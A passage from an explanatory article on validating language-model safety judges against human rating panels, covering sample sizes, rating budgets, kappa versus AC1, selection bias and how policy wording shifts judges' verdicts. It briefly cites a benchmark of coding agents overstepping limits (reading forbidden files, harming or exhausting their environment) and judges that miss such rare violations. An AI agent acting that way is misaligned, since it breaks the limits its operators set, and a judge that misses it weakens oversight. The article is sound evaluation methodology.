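
In the last column, each of the twelve raters labels a different set of twelve replies, and every reply gets three labels. This design has the lowest error for both quantities and costs the same as the original, but the developer loses the detailed vote on each reply. With only three votes, the developer can't distinguish a reply that divides people evenly from one that bothers a quarter of them. Raters who see different replies are also harder to compare.

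A bootstrap that resamples individual labels also wrongly treats them as independent. In a large collection of film ratings analyzed in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), differences between films contributed about 56,000 times as much to the true variance of the average rating as resampling individual ratings would suggest, because popular films had so many ratings. On the constructed panel, resampling individual labels would divide the reply variance by 144 instead of 12.

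*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) resamples the table's rows (replies) and columns (raters) independently. If one repetition draws reply 6 three times and a rater twice, that rater's label on reply 6 counts six times. This is much closer to the truth but not exact, and *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof by McCullagh that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for data of this kind. Replies sometimes come in groups too. Afrasyab's 50 replies answered only 33 prompts, so he resampled prompts and kept the replies to each one together.

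### How to divide a rating budget

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the choice between more replies and more raters on a larger scale in *Forest vs Tree*. They built a simulator, based on real collections of ratings, that generates a pool of human raters, a model whose answers follow the same pattern as theirs, and a worse model with some of its answers altered at random. They divided budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings in different ways and checked which divisions let a significance test detect the worse model.

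The best way to divide the budget between items and ratings per item depended mostly on the measure. Majority accuracy is how often a model's most common answer matches the raters'. Total variation measures how far the model's share of each answer is from the raters'. The table shows the smallest successful budget when the worse model had 30% of its answers altered, and the number of ratings per item that gave the clearest result.

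| Ratings of | Majority accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, by raters in 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Majority accuracy benefits more from extra items than from extra ratings per item, because each item contributes only one match or miss. Extra ratings can make an item's majority label more reliable, but in the simulator they also helped the worse model. It gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so its random errors were outvoted. The better model scored higher in 86% of simulations when 2,500 ratings covered 2,500 items, but in only 41% when they covered 25 items with 100 ratings each, partly because the two models then often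 tied.

Measuring how divided people are over a reply takes more raters, because a single rating can't show disagreement. If half the population would object to a reply, the share of raters who object has a standard error of 29 percentage points with three raters and 14 with twelve.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, their account of the study, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items for developers who want to match the majority and more raters for those who want to capture the range of opinion. They say the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are divided well between items and raters. The constructed panel has 144 ratings, about a seventh of that.

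This is sensible general advice, but the table shouldn't be followed exactly. Five hundred ratings at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations. That may be enough to detect that a simulated model is worse, but hardly anyone would judge a real chatbot on so few. The researchers also looked for the division that gave the narrowest confidence intervals. For total variation on DICES, this was seven ratings per conversation, which would cover about 71 conversations. They tried only one way of making a model worse and didn't check their results by collecting new ratings. Their simulated models also differ from a judge that gives each reply a single label.

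The advice for majority accuracy is less settled than the blog post suggests. Pandita and colleagues later ran simulations that resampled the real ratings instead of fitting a distribution to them. On DICES, they needed 5,000 ratings to detect the difference in accuracy, and 40 ratings per conversation gave the best result. On toxic comments, one rating per item was still best. They now encourage creators of evaluation datasets to consider more annotators for each input.

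Other studies also disagree about how many ratings to collect per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating *n* documents once each ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. The second study had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't test a large panel. Its result is still good evidence for developers who only want to know which of several systems has the highest average score.

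To check one judge on contested replies, a reasonable compromise is to have a few people label many replies and a larger panel label a random subset of them. The first set of labels can be used to estimate how often the judge is right, and the second shows how divided people are.

### How many replies are enough

The textbook formula can be turned round to plan a study. It is accurate enough for this purpose, because the answers are well above a dozen:

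number of replies = 1.96² × expected rate × (1 − expected rate) / (margin of error)²

If the developer expects 80% agreement and wants the interval to extend about 10 points either way, they need 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01, or about 62 replies. A margin of 5 points requires about 246, since halving the margin takes four times as many replies. Twelve replies give a margin of about 23 points.

Showing that a judge is nearly as good as a person takes more than fifteen replies. Suppose the judge and the person match the standard equally often, but on 20% of replies only one of them does. The developer then needs about 124 replies to have an 80% chance of showing that the judge is no more than 10 percentage points worse, with a 5% risk of approving a judge that is exactly 10 points worse. A margin of 5 points requires about 495 replies.

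Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 replies for the alternative annotator test. Omar and colleagues say that about 100 often suffice for AltRA-Test, the other replacement test. In their simulations, it passed 88% of the judges that were better than the raters with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. It passed fewer than 5% of the judges that were worse than the raters at every size they tried.

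For judges that passed with 300 items on real datasets, Omar and colleagues looked for the smallest number of items that would have been enough. Most judges needed an average of 70 to 150, and the median was 111. These figures exclude judges that needed more than 300. Their main simulations used four possible labels and six raters per item, and they found that yes-or-no labels or fewer raters required more items. A developer who labels replies only as acceptable or unacceptable should probably treat 100 items as a minimum.

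For fewer than 30 replies, Calderon and colleagues suggest replacing the t-test with a rank test such as Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which orders the differences between the judge and a rater by size, then checks whether they mostly favour one side. The rank test doesn't assume that the differences follow a normal curve, but with only twelve replies it can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose the judge and a trained rater tie on all twelve. After the developer subtracts the test's margin of 0.15, every difference is slightly in the judge's favour, and the rank test gives a p-value of about 0.0002. Yet if the rater were truly better on 15% of replies and the judge on none, they would still tie on all twelve 14% of the time.

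Arawjo says developers who use human labels to correct a judge's average need at least 30 labels for each chatbot or condition they measure. He also recommends choosing the labelled replies at random and keeping them separate from those used to improve the judge.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that researchers seldom justify the size of their validation samples and often use whichever items are convenient. It treats human ratings as the quantity to estimate and the judge's ratings as cheap extra information. Its formulas give how many of each to collect, based on how well the judge's ratings predict the human ones. This is a better basis for planning than any fixed number, but it requires a rough estimate of how well the judge predicts human ratings.

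### Good uses for twelve replies

A twelve-reply study can detect a judge that is failing badly. Suppose the developer decides beforehand to revise any judge that matches eight or fewer of twelve clear majorities. A judge that chooses by coin toss has a 93% chance of failing this test, while one with a true agreement rate of 90% has less than a 3% chance. The test is much worse at detecting mediocre judges, since one with a true agreement rate of 75% will pass about two times in three.

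The developer can also learn from single mistakes. A type of error that affects one reply in five has a 93% chance of appearing at least once among twelve random replies. For an error that affects one in twenty, the chance is only 46%, so not seeing an error is weak evidence that it is rare.

Twelve replies are also enough to start revising the instructions. The developer can ask the raters what they thought the criterion meant on replies 6, 7 and 8, then rewrite it for both the raters and the judge. The developer then needs new replies to measure the improvement, because a judge whose prompt has been adjusted until it gets these twelve right will score well on them. Arawjo gives the same warning about judges that people improve after a disappointing check.

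Finally, a pilot can help plan a larger study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used 30 items from a general-knowledge benchmark to estimate how much of the variance came from the items, the wording of the prompt and other sources. Items accounted for about 80%, so the plan was to use the remaining 170 items before trying more prompts. This roughly halved the error compared with simpler plans. The budget was for model calls rather than people's time, but a developer can use the same method to choose between adding raters and adding replies.

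The developer should treat the pilot's score cautiously when deciding how many new replies to collect. If the judge's true agreement were 82%, as seen on the constructed panel, 58 new replies would give a margin of error of 10 percentage points. If it were 52%, the lower end of the Wilson interval, the same margin would require 96, so the developer should plan for 96.

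## How the choice of ambiguous replies shapes the score

A developer who tests a judge on a hundred replies has to choose which hundred. A random sample shows how the judge performs on the chatbot's everyday output, but it may contain few ambiguous replies. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, counted only about 10% of the items in one safety benchmark as ambiguous. At that rate, twelve random replies would include one or two. Developers who care about ambiguous replies therefore search for them, and their search method affects the score.

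### Three rules, three scores

The developer can pick replies that split an earlier panel, that the judge is unsure about, or that a researcher finds hard. In the table below, the judge counts as unsure about a reply if at least two of its ten runs gave a label other than its usual one, and the researcher's picks are invented.

| Rule | Replies chosen from the constructed panel | Judge's matches with the majority |
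|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 to 12 | 9 of 11 |
| Panel split seven to five or evenly | 6, 7, 8 | 0 of 2 |
| Judge unsure | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2 of 4 |
| Researcher finds them hard | 3, 5, 10 | 3 of 3 |

The same judge scores anywhere from 0% to 100% across the rules for choosing ambiguous replies. Scores from samples this small would vary anyway, but each rule also adds a bias that a larger sample wouldn't remove.

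### Why an even split looks less even the second time

A panel can split evenly because the population is divided or because of who happened to be on the panel. If 70% of people would accept a reply, twelve random raters will still split six to six about 8% of the time. If exactly half would accept it, they will split evenly 23% of the time. If the chatbot produces three times as many replies of the first kind as of the second, slightly more than half of the ties will come from replies that most people would accept.

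Chance helped produce the ties, so the tied replies look less divided when fresh raters label them. Under the uniform prior used earlier, a second panel of twelve would tie again only 16% of the time. It would produce a majority of eight or more 53% of the time, compared with 39% if the population were evenly split.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, showed that the majority label on an ambiguous item can change when more people label it. Their raters read a short text and decided whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers took items on which only three of five earlier raters had agreed and collected 100 new labels for each. The majority label changed on 25% of the 1,514 items from one collection and 32% of the 1,599 from another.

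In one item, a woman was sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and three of the five original raters thought it was definitely correct that she was listening to music. Of the 100 new raters, 93 chose "neither". Another item also split the original raters three to two, but the new raters split 50 to 50 on it. The original votes looked the same for both items, although only the second was really contested.

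Items chosen for their close votes were more divisive on average. On a disagreement measure where 0 means everyone agrees, the chosen items from the first collection averaged 0.80, while a pilot sample of items on which all five raters had agreed averaged 0.31. Some labels may also have changed because the new study used different raters and stricter quality control.

Unreliable majority labels lower even a good judge's score, so the developer should use one panel to find ambiguous replies and a new, larger panel to label them. The developer shouldn't combine the two sets of votes, because the replies were chosen for having close votes in the first set.

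### Replies that confuse the judge or the researcher

Testing judges only on replies about which one judge is unsure biases the comparison against that judge. Suppose judges A and B are each wrong on 20 of 100 replies, and their errors are unrelated. A is unsure about 30 of the replies and gets 15 of those wrong. On these 30, A scores 50% and B scores about 80%, although both score 80% on the full set. This selection also leaves out the five replies that A got wrong with confidence, which may be the errors the developer most needs to know about.

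Phang, Chen and colleagues tested a similar rule in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They trained simple classifiers on one language model's representation of each item, removed the items that the classifiers usually got right, and tested many models on the rest. They repeated this with 18 models as the filter. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

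The ranking of the models depended on which one was used as the filter, and a model did especially badly on items it had been used to select. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human raters disagreed, so small differences between models depended on the most contested labels. These models are old, and the filter selected items that a model got wrong, not items on which its confidence was low. But anyone who compares several judges on replies chosen with one of them has the same problem.

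The number of replies chosen as ambiguous also depends on the judge. Weng and colleagues ran identical prompts three times, and their figures imply that verdicts were mixed on about 10% of items for GPT-5.4 mini but only 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A developer who used mixed verdicts to label replies as ambiguous would therefore label about ten times as many with GPT-5.4 mini.

A researcher's sense of difficulty doesn't depend on the judge, but it is only one rater's opinion. A physician might find a reply about drug doses easy when other raters would split over it, and struggle with one that nearly everyone accepts. Researchers who have already seen the judge's labels may also favour replies it got wrong, and nobody else can apply a researcher's personal sense of difficulty to new replies. Having several people nominate hard replies before the judge labels anything would reduce these problems.

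Whichever rule the developer uses, the score on selected replies is a poor guide to the judge's overall accuracy unless the developer adjusts for the selection. Weng and colleagues made half of their main sample ambiguous so that they could study ambiguous items closely. If a judge were right on 95% of clear items and 60% of ambiguous ones, it would score 77.5% on that sample. With ambiguous items at their usual 10%, its overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%, or 91.5%. The developer should report the two groups separately and weight any combined score by their natural proportions.

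### When nearly every reply is acceptable

The choice of replies also determines how often the majority uses each label. In the constructed panel, the majority rejected six replies and accepted five, but it would accept most everyday replies from a well-behaved chatbot. Suppose that, in a new set of twelve replies, the judge and the majority both accept the same ten. The judge rejects one of the remaining two and the majority rejects the other, so they agree on 83% of the replies.

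Each party accepts 11/12 of the replies, so expected agreement is (11/12)² + (1/12)², or 84.7%, and:

Cohen's kappa = (0.833 − 0.847) / (1 − 0.847) = **−0.09**

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls high raw agreement with low kappa the **kappa paradox**. Yet the low kappa here reflects a real failure, because the judge accepted the one reply that the majority found unacceptable. A judge that accepted every reply without reading it would match the majority on 11 of the 12 replies, or 92%.

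Recent studies interpret such figures differently. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with people on whether an agent had broken the limits on reading files. Its kappas were −0.01 and −0.02 on two much rarer violations, harming the computing environment and exhausting its resources. The paper attributes these low scores largely to the paradox, since a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when nearly every label is the same. But neither the paradox nor high raw agreement shows that the judge can detect rare violations, because a judge that never reported one would also have high raw agreement.

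Kappa can also be exactly 0 when the raters' labels are sensible. If one rater gives every item the same label, observed agreement always equals expected agreement. This happened with one of two annotators on a subset of items in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that uses social media posts to track harms from AI.

### Kappa, AC1 or the whole table

The argument for kappa is that a judge shouldn't score well merely by labeling most replies as fine when most of them are. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* uses kappa because the judges were expected to use one label much more than the other. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, defend it with an example in which two raters each give a positive label 90% of the time. Their raw agreement can't fall below 80%, so 80% is poor, and kappa correctly scores it at −0.11.

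Supporters of **Gwet's AC1** think kappa removes too much. If ten replies are plainly fine, the judge and the majority probably agree on them because both can see that, not by chance. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on some items, and that they guess by tossing a fair coin. It has the same form as kappa, with a different estimate of chance agreement:

chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

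Here *p* is the average share of replies that the two parties call unacceptable. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's estimate of chance agreement can't exceed 0.5, while kappa's can approach 1. In the example above, *p* is 1/12, chance agreement is 0.153, and AC1 is 0.80. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) compares the two coefficients on psychiatric diagnoses of 67 patients and favours AC1 as the more stable, though Gwet was a coauthor.

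Vach and Gerke reply that the estimate 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) is the rate at which two independent raters would *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as labels become more lopsided, and can be close to 1 even when the two sets of labels are unrelated. In their example with the lowest possible agreement, AC1 is 0.76. They also object to using the Landis and Koch words for AC1, because its values are usually higher than kappa's.

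Comparing three judges on the new set of twelve replies shows what is at stake. The majority rejects one reply each time.

| Judge | Both reject | Only judge rejects | Only majority rejects | Both accept | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects one wrong reply | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 83% | −0.09 | 0.80 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 92% | 0 | 0.91 |
| Rejects the right reply and a wrong one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 92% | 0.63 | 0.89 |

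AC1 scores the judge that accepts everything slightly higher than the one that caught the unacceptable reply, which is a serious flaw for a safety check. Kappa ranks them correctly, but one label moves it from −0.09 to 0.63, so it isn't dependable on twelve replies either.

The best choice for a small study is to report the four counts, along with the score of a judge that accepts everything. Readers can then calculate any coefficient they prefer. They can also see that the majority rejected only one reply, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether the judge can catch bad ones. On the constructed panel, where the labels are nearly balanced, the choice of coefficient hardly matters, since kappa is 0.63 and AC1 is 0.64. A judge that accepted everything would match only 5 of the panel's 11 majority labels.

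Easy replies can inflate kappa too. If the developer added to the constructed panel twenty replies that the judge and every rater accepted, kappa would rise from 0.63 to 0.79. When a sample has too few rejected replies, the developer can get more by drawing a larger random sample, or by selecting replies deliberately and applying the adjustment for natural proportions. If the majority rejects one reply in twelve, a random sample needs about 120 replies to include ten rejected ones.

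### What low agreement on ambiguous replies means

Even if the developer has chosen the replies carefully, the judge may often disagree with the majority on the ambiguous ones. The developer can't tell why from the score alone. The judge may be making mistakes, but the disagreement can also come from gaps in the instructions or differences of values, just as it can among human raters.

Weng and colleagues studied how much a judge's verdict depends on its instructions. They used records of AI agents' actions, which differ from chatbot replies but raise a similar question about safety. In one benchmark, people had labelled 1,476 records under both a strict and a lenient standard. The researchers called a record ambiguous if its two labels differed, and sampled 150 ambiguous records and 150 clear ones. For some tests, they added 200 records from a second benchmark. Defining ambiguity by human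 labels avoids the bias of using the judge's own uncertainty.

The researchers then reworded the safety policy without altering its meaning, by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each new version meant the same as the original. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". They also ran identical prompts repeatedly to measure how often verdicts changed by chance.

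| Judge | Verdicts that changed between identical runs | Extra changes after equivalent rewording | Verdicts that changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The figures for GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol in the middle column are consistent with rewording having no effect. Moving exceptions to the front was the most disruptive change for two of the other three judges, adding 9.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the policy became more lenient, 515 of the 516 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, so the judges clearly responded to the standard.

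Switching to a lenient policy changed Claude Haiku's verdicts about nine times as often as rewording did, and Gemini's more than four times as often. The paper therefore overstates its results when it concludes that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength" and can't tell them apart. Rewording is still a problem because it affected clear records too, adding between 2.7 and 6.5 percentage points on those alone for the four smaller judges.

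The researchers also report that 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were unreasonable, by which they mean that the verdict changed on a clear record after an equivalent rewording. That range is hard to interpret because it seems to include ordinary variation between runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 31% even though rewording caused no changes beyond that variation.

For a developer with ambiguous replies, the strict and lenient policies matter most. If changing the standard reverses a third to two thirds of verdicts, a judge and a panel can disagree often just because the instructions don't say how serious a problem must be. The developer should test the policy the product will use, because a judge's sensitivity to rewording can change with the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by rewording under the first policy tested and the most affected under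 the second.

### When judges agree with one another

Some developers run several judges and treat their agreement as a sign that they are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found that it can be misleading. Three people and five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored 1,182 chatbot answers about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of scorers:

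| Quality scored | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

Task quality depended on constraints that a scorer could check, while the researchers treat the other two qualities as subjective. On the two subjective qualities, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. The judges therefore shared some tendency that the people didn't, and adding more judges like them would reinforce it. A larger group of judges showed the same pattern when choosing the better of two pieces of medical advice. Their kappa was 0.445 with one another but only 0.128 with people.

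The researchers say the judges share a blind spot, which may be right for linguistic acceptability, where native speakers are the obvious authority. The case is less clear for hallucinations, since whether an answer contains an invented fact isn't purely a matter of taste. The judges might have known less about the culture and missed errors that people caught, or they might have caught errors that people missed. Correlations can't show which happened. The study also can't show that subjectivity caused the gap, because its comparison included only one checkable quality.

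The result also means that a developer who selects ambiguous replies by finding those that divide several judges will miss the ones on which all the judges agree but people don't.

### Finding the cause

No single check separates the possible causes of low agreement, but three inexpensive ones give different results for each:

| Check | Judge error | Gap in the instructions | Difference of values |
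|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify the instructions for the judge and fresh raters | Raters agree, but the judge still differs | Raters agree more, and the judge joins them | Raters stay divided |
| Have the same raters label again | Raters keep their labels | Raters may keep or change their labels | Raters keep their labels |
| Ask raters for reasons | Raters give similar reasons that the judge's label ignores | Raters read the rule differently | Raters read the rule the same way but weigh it differently |

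Clarifying the instructions works best if the developer changes one thing at a time. For the reply about the father's car, the developer might add that two near-misses count as a serious danger. If fresh raters then agree, the missing threshold was the problem, but not if they still disagree about whether a daughter may deceive her father. As a control, the developer can also reword the instructions without changing their meaning. If that changes the judge's labels as much as the clarification does, the developer has learned more about the judge's sensitivity to wording than about the rule.

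Repeat ratings reveal slips and wavering, but a careless rater can make the same mistake twice. Nie and colleagues therefore mixed in items with known answers. New workers had to pass a test of five easy items, followed by a training round. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%. On two of the three datasets, about 40% of workers failed the first test. The known answers came from items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier raters had agreed. Using ambiguous replies as checks would exclude raters for holding a minority view.

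The reasons raters give reveal the most about the instructions. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected labels and explanations from at least ten people per item. In one item, raters judged whether a text mentioning that a museum was displaying wax models supported or contradicted the statement that thousands of people come to see them. The original raters had unanimously said it did neither. Among the new raters, that label got 73% of the vote, and 23% went to the label that the statement followed from the text.

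The explanations show why. One person noted that the text didn't mention visitor numbers, while another reasoned that museums usually attract many visitors. They disagreed over whether to use general knowledge, which the instructions could settle. A third person thought two opposite labels could both be justified. This is rating indeterminacy, which a forced choice conceals. Even a unanimous vote by a small panel can hide a gap in the instructions, so the developer should also ask people to explain their labels for a few clear replies.

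The judge can also give reasons, but a developer can't assume that they explain its label. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed research on the ethical competence of language models and found no paper that had tested whether a model's verdict was based on its stated justification.

### Whether matching verdicts shows ethical competence

Snoswell and colleagues object to the whole exercise on more basic grounds. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, all but one of which tested the verdicts models reached. Fifty-two compared those verdicts with a reference answer, such as the judgement of crowd workers or experts. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning one that a sensible person could defend.

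They argue that most moral questions above a certain level of complexity have no reference answer, because reasonable people disagree about them. Combining votes doesn't create one, since different methods give different results and the combined judgements can contradict one another. They would instead ask whether a model avoids unreasonable verdicts, justifies its verdicts well, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. By that standard, the constructed panel's judge may have done nothing wrong on reply 6, where five of the twelve raters agreed with it.

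*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) adds an analogy with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to sums would reproduce their mistakes, so it wouldn't be good at arithmetic. Similarly, a judge could learn which replies people dislike without understanding what is wrong with them.

They tested moral reasoning more directly by asking six language models and members of the public to identify what mattered in a case, weigh it, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. On twelve cases from published research, 590 assessors rated every model's answers at least as good as the public's on each of these tasks, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each case. The researchers then wrote new cases that buried the morally important facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly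 worse than people at finding those facts. The models are now old, but the reversal shows again how much a score can depend on the cases a researcher chooses.

Scoring a judge's reasoning instead of its labels doesn't avoid the problem of human disagreement. In the first experiment, an average of 72% of assessors chose the more popular answer in each comparison. With about twelve assessors per comparison, random choices would have produced about 61%. Snoswell and colleagues also found that nearly all the papers that assessed the quality of reasoning relied on people to do it, so a developer who takes this approach will still need a panel.

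Some developers only want to know whether the public would find a chatbot's reply acceptable. For that purpose, a language-model judge needs only to predict the public's verdicts, including any that a philosopher would call mistaken, and comparing it with a panel drawn from the relevant public is a fair test.

This argument doesn't help a developer whose judge enforces a rule about harm. If most raters misread the rule, a judge that predicts their votes will make the same mistake, and if the raters are too lenient, an equally lenient judge will look accurate.

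Even a judge that only predicts verdicts may need some grasp of what makes replies unacceptable. Kilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewording cases without changing their moral content reversed models' verdicts. A judge that relies on wording can match people's verdicts in a study but fail when the chatbot phrases the same advice differently. The developer can test for this by rewording some replies, checking with a few raters that the new versions deserve the same labels, and running the judge again.
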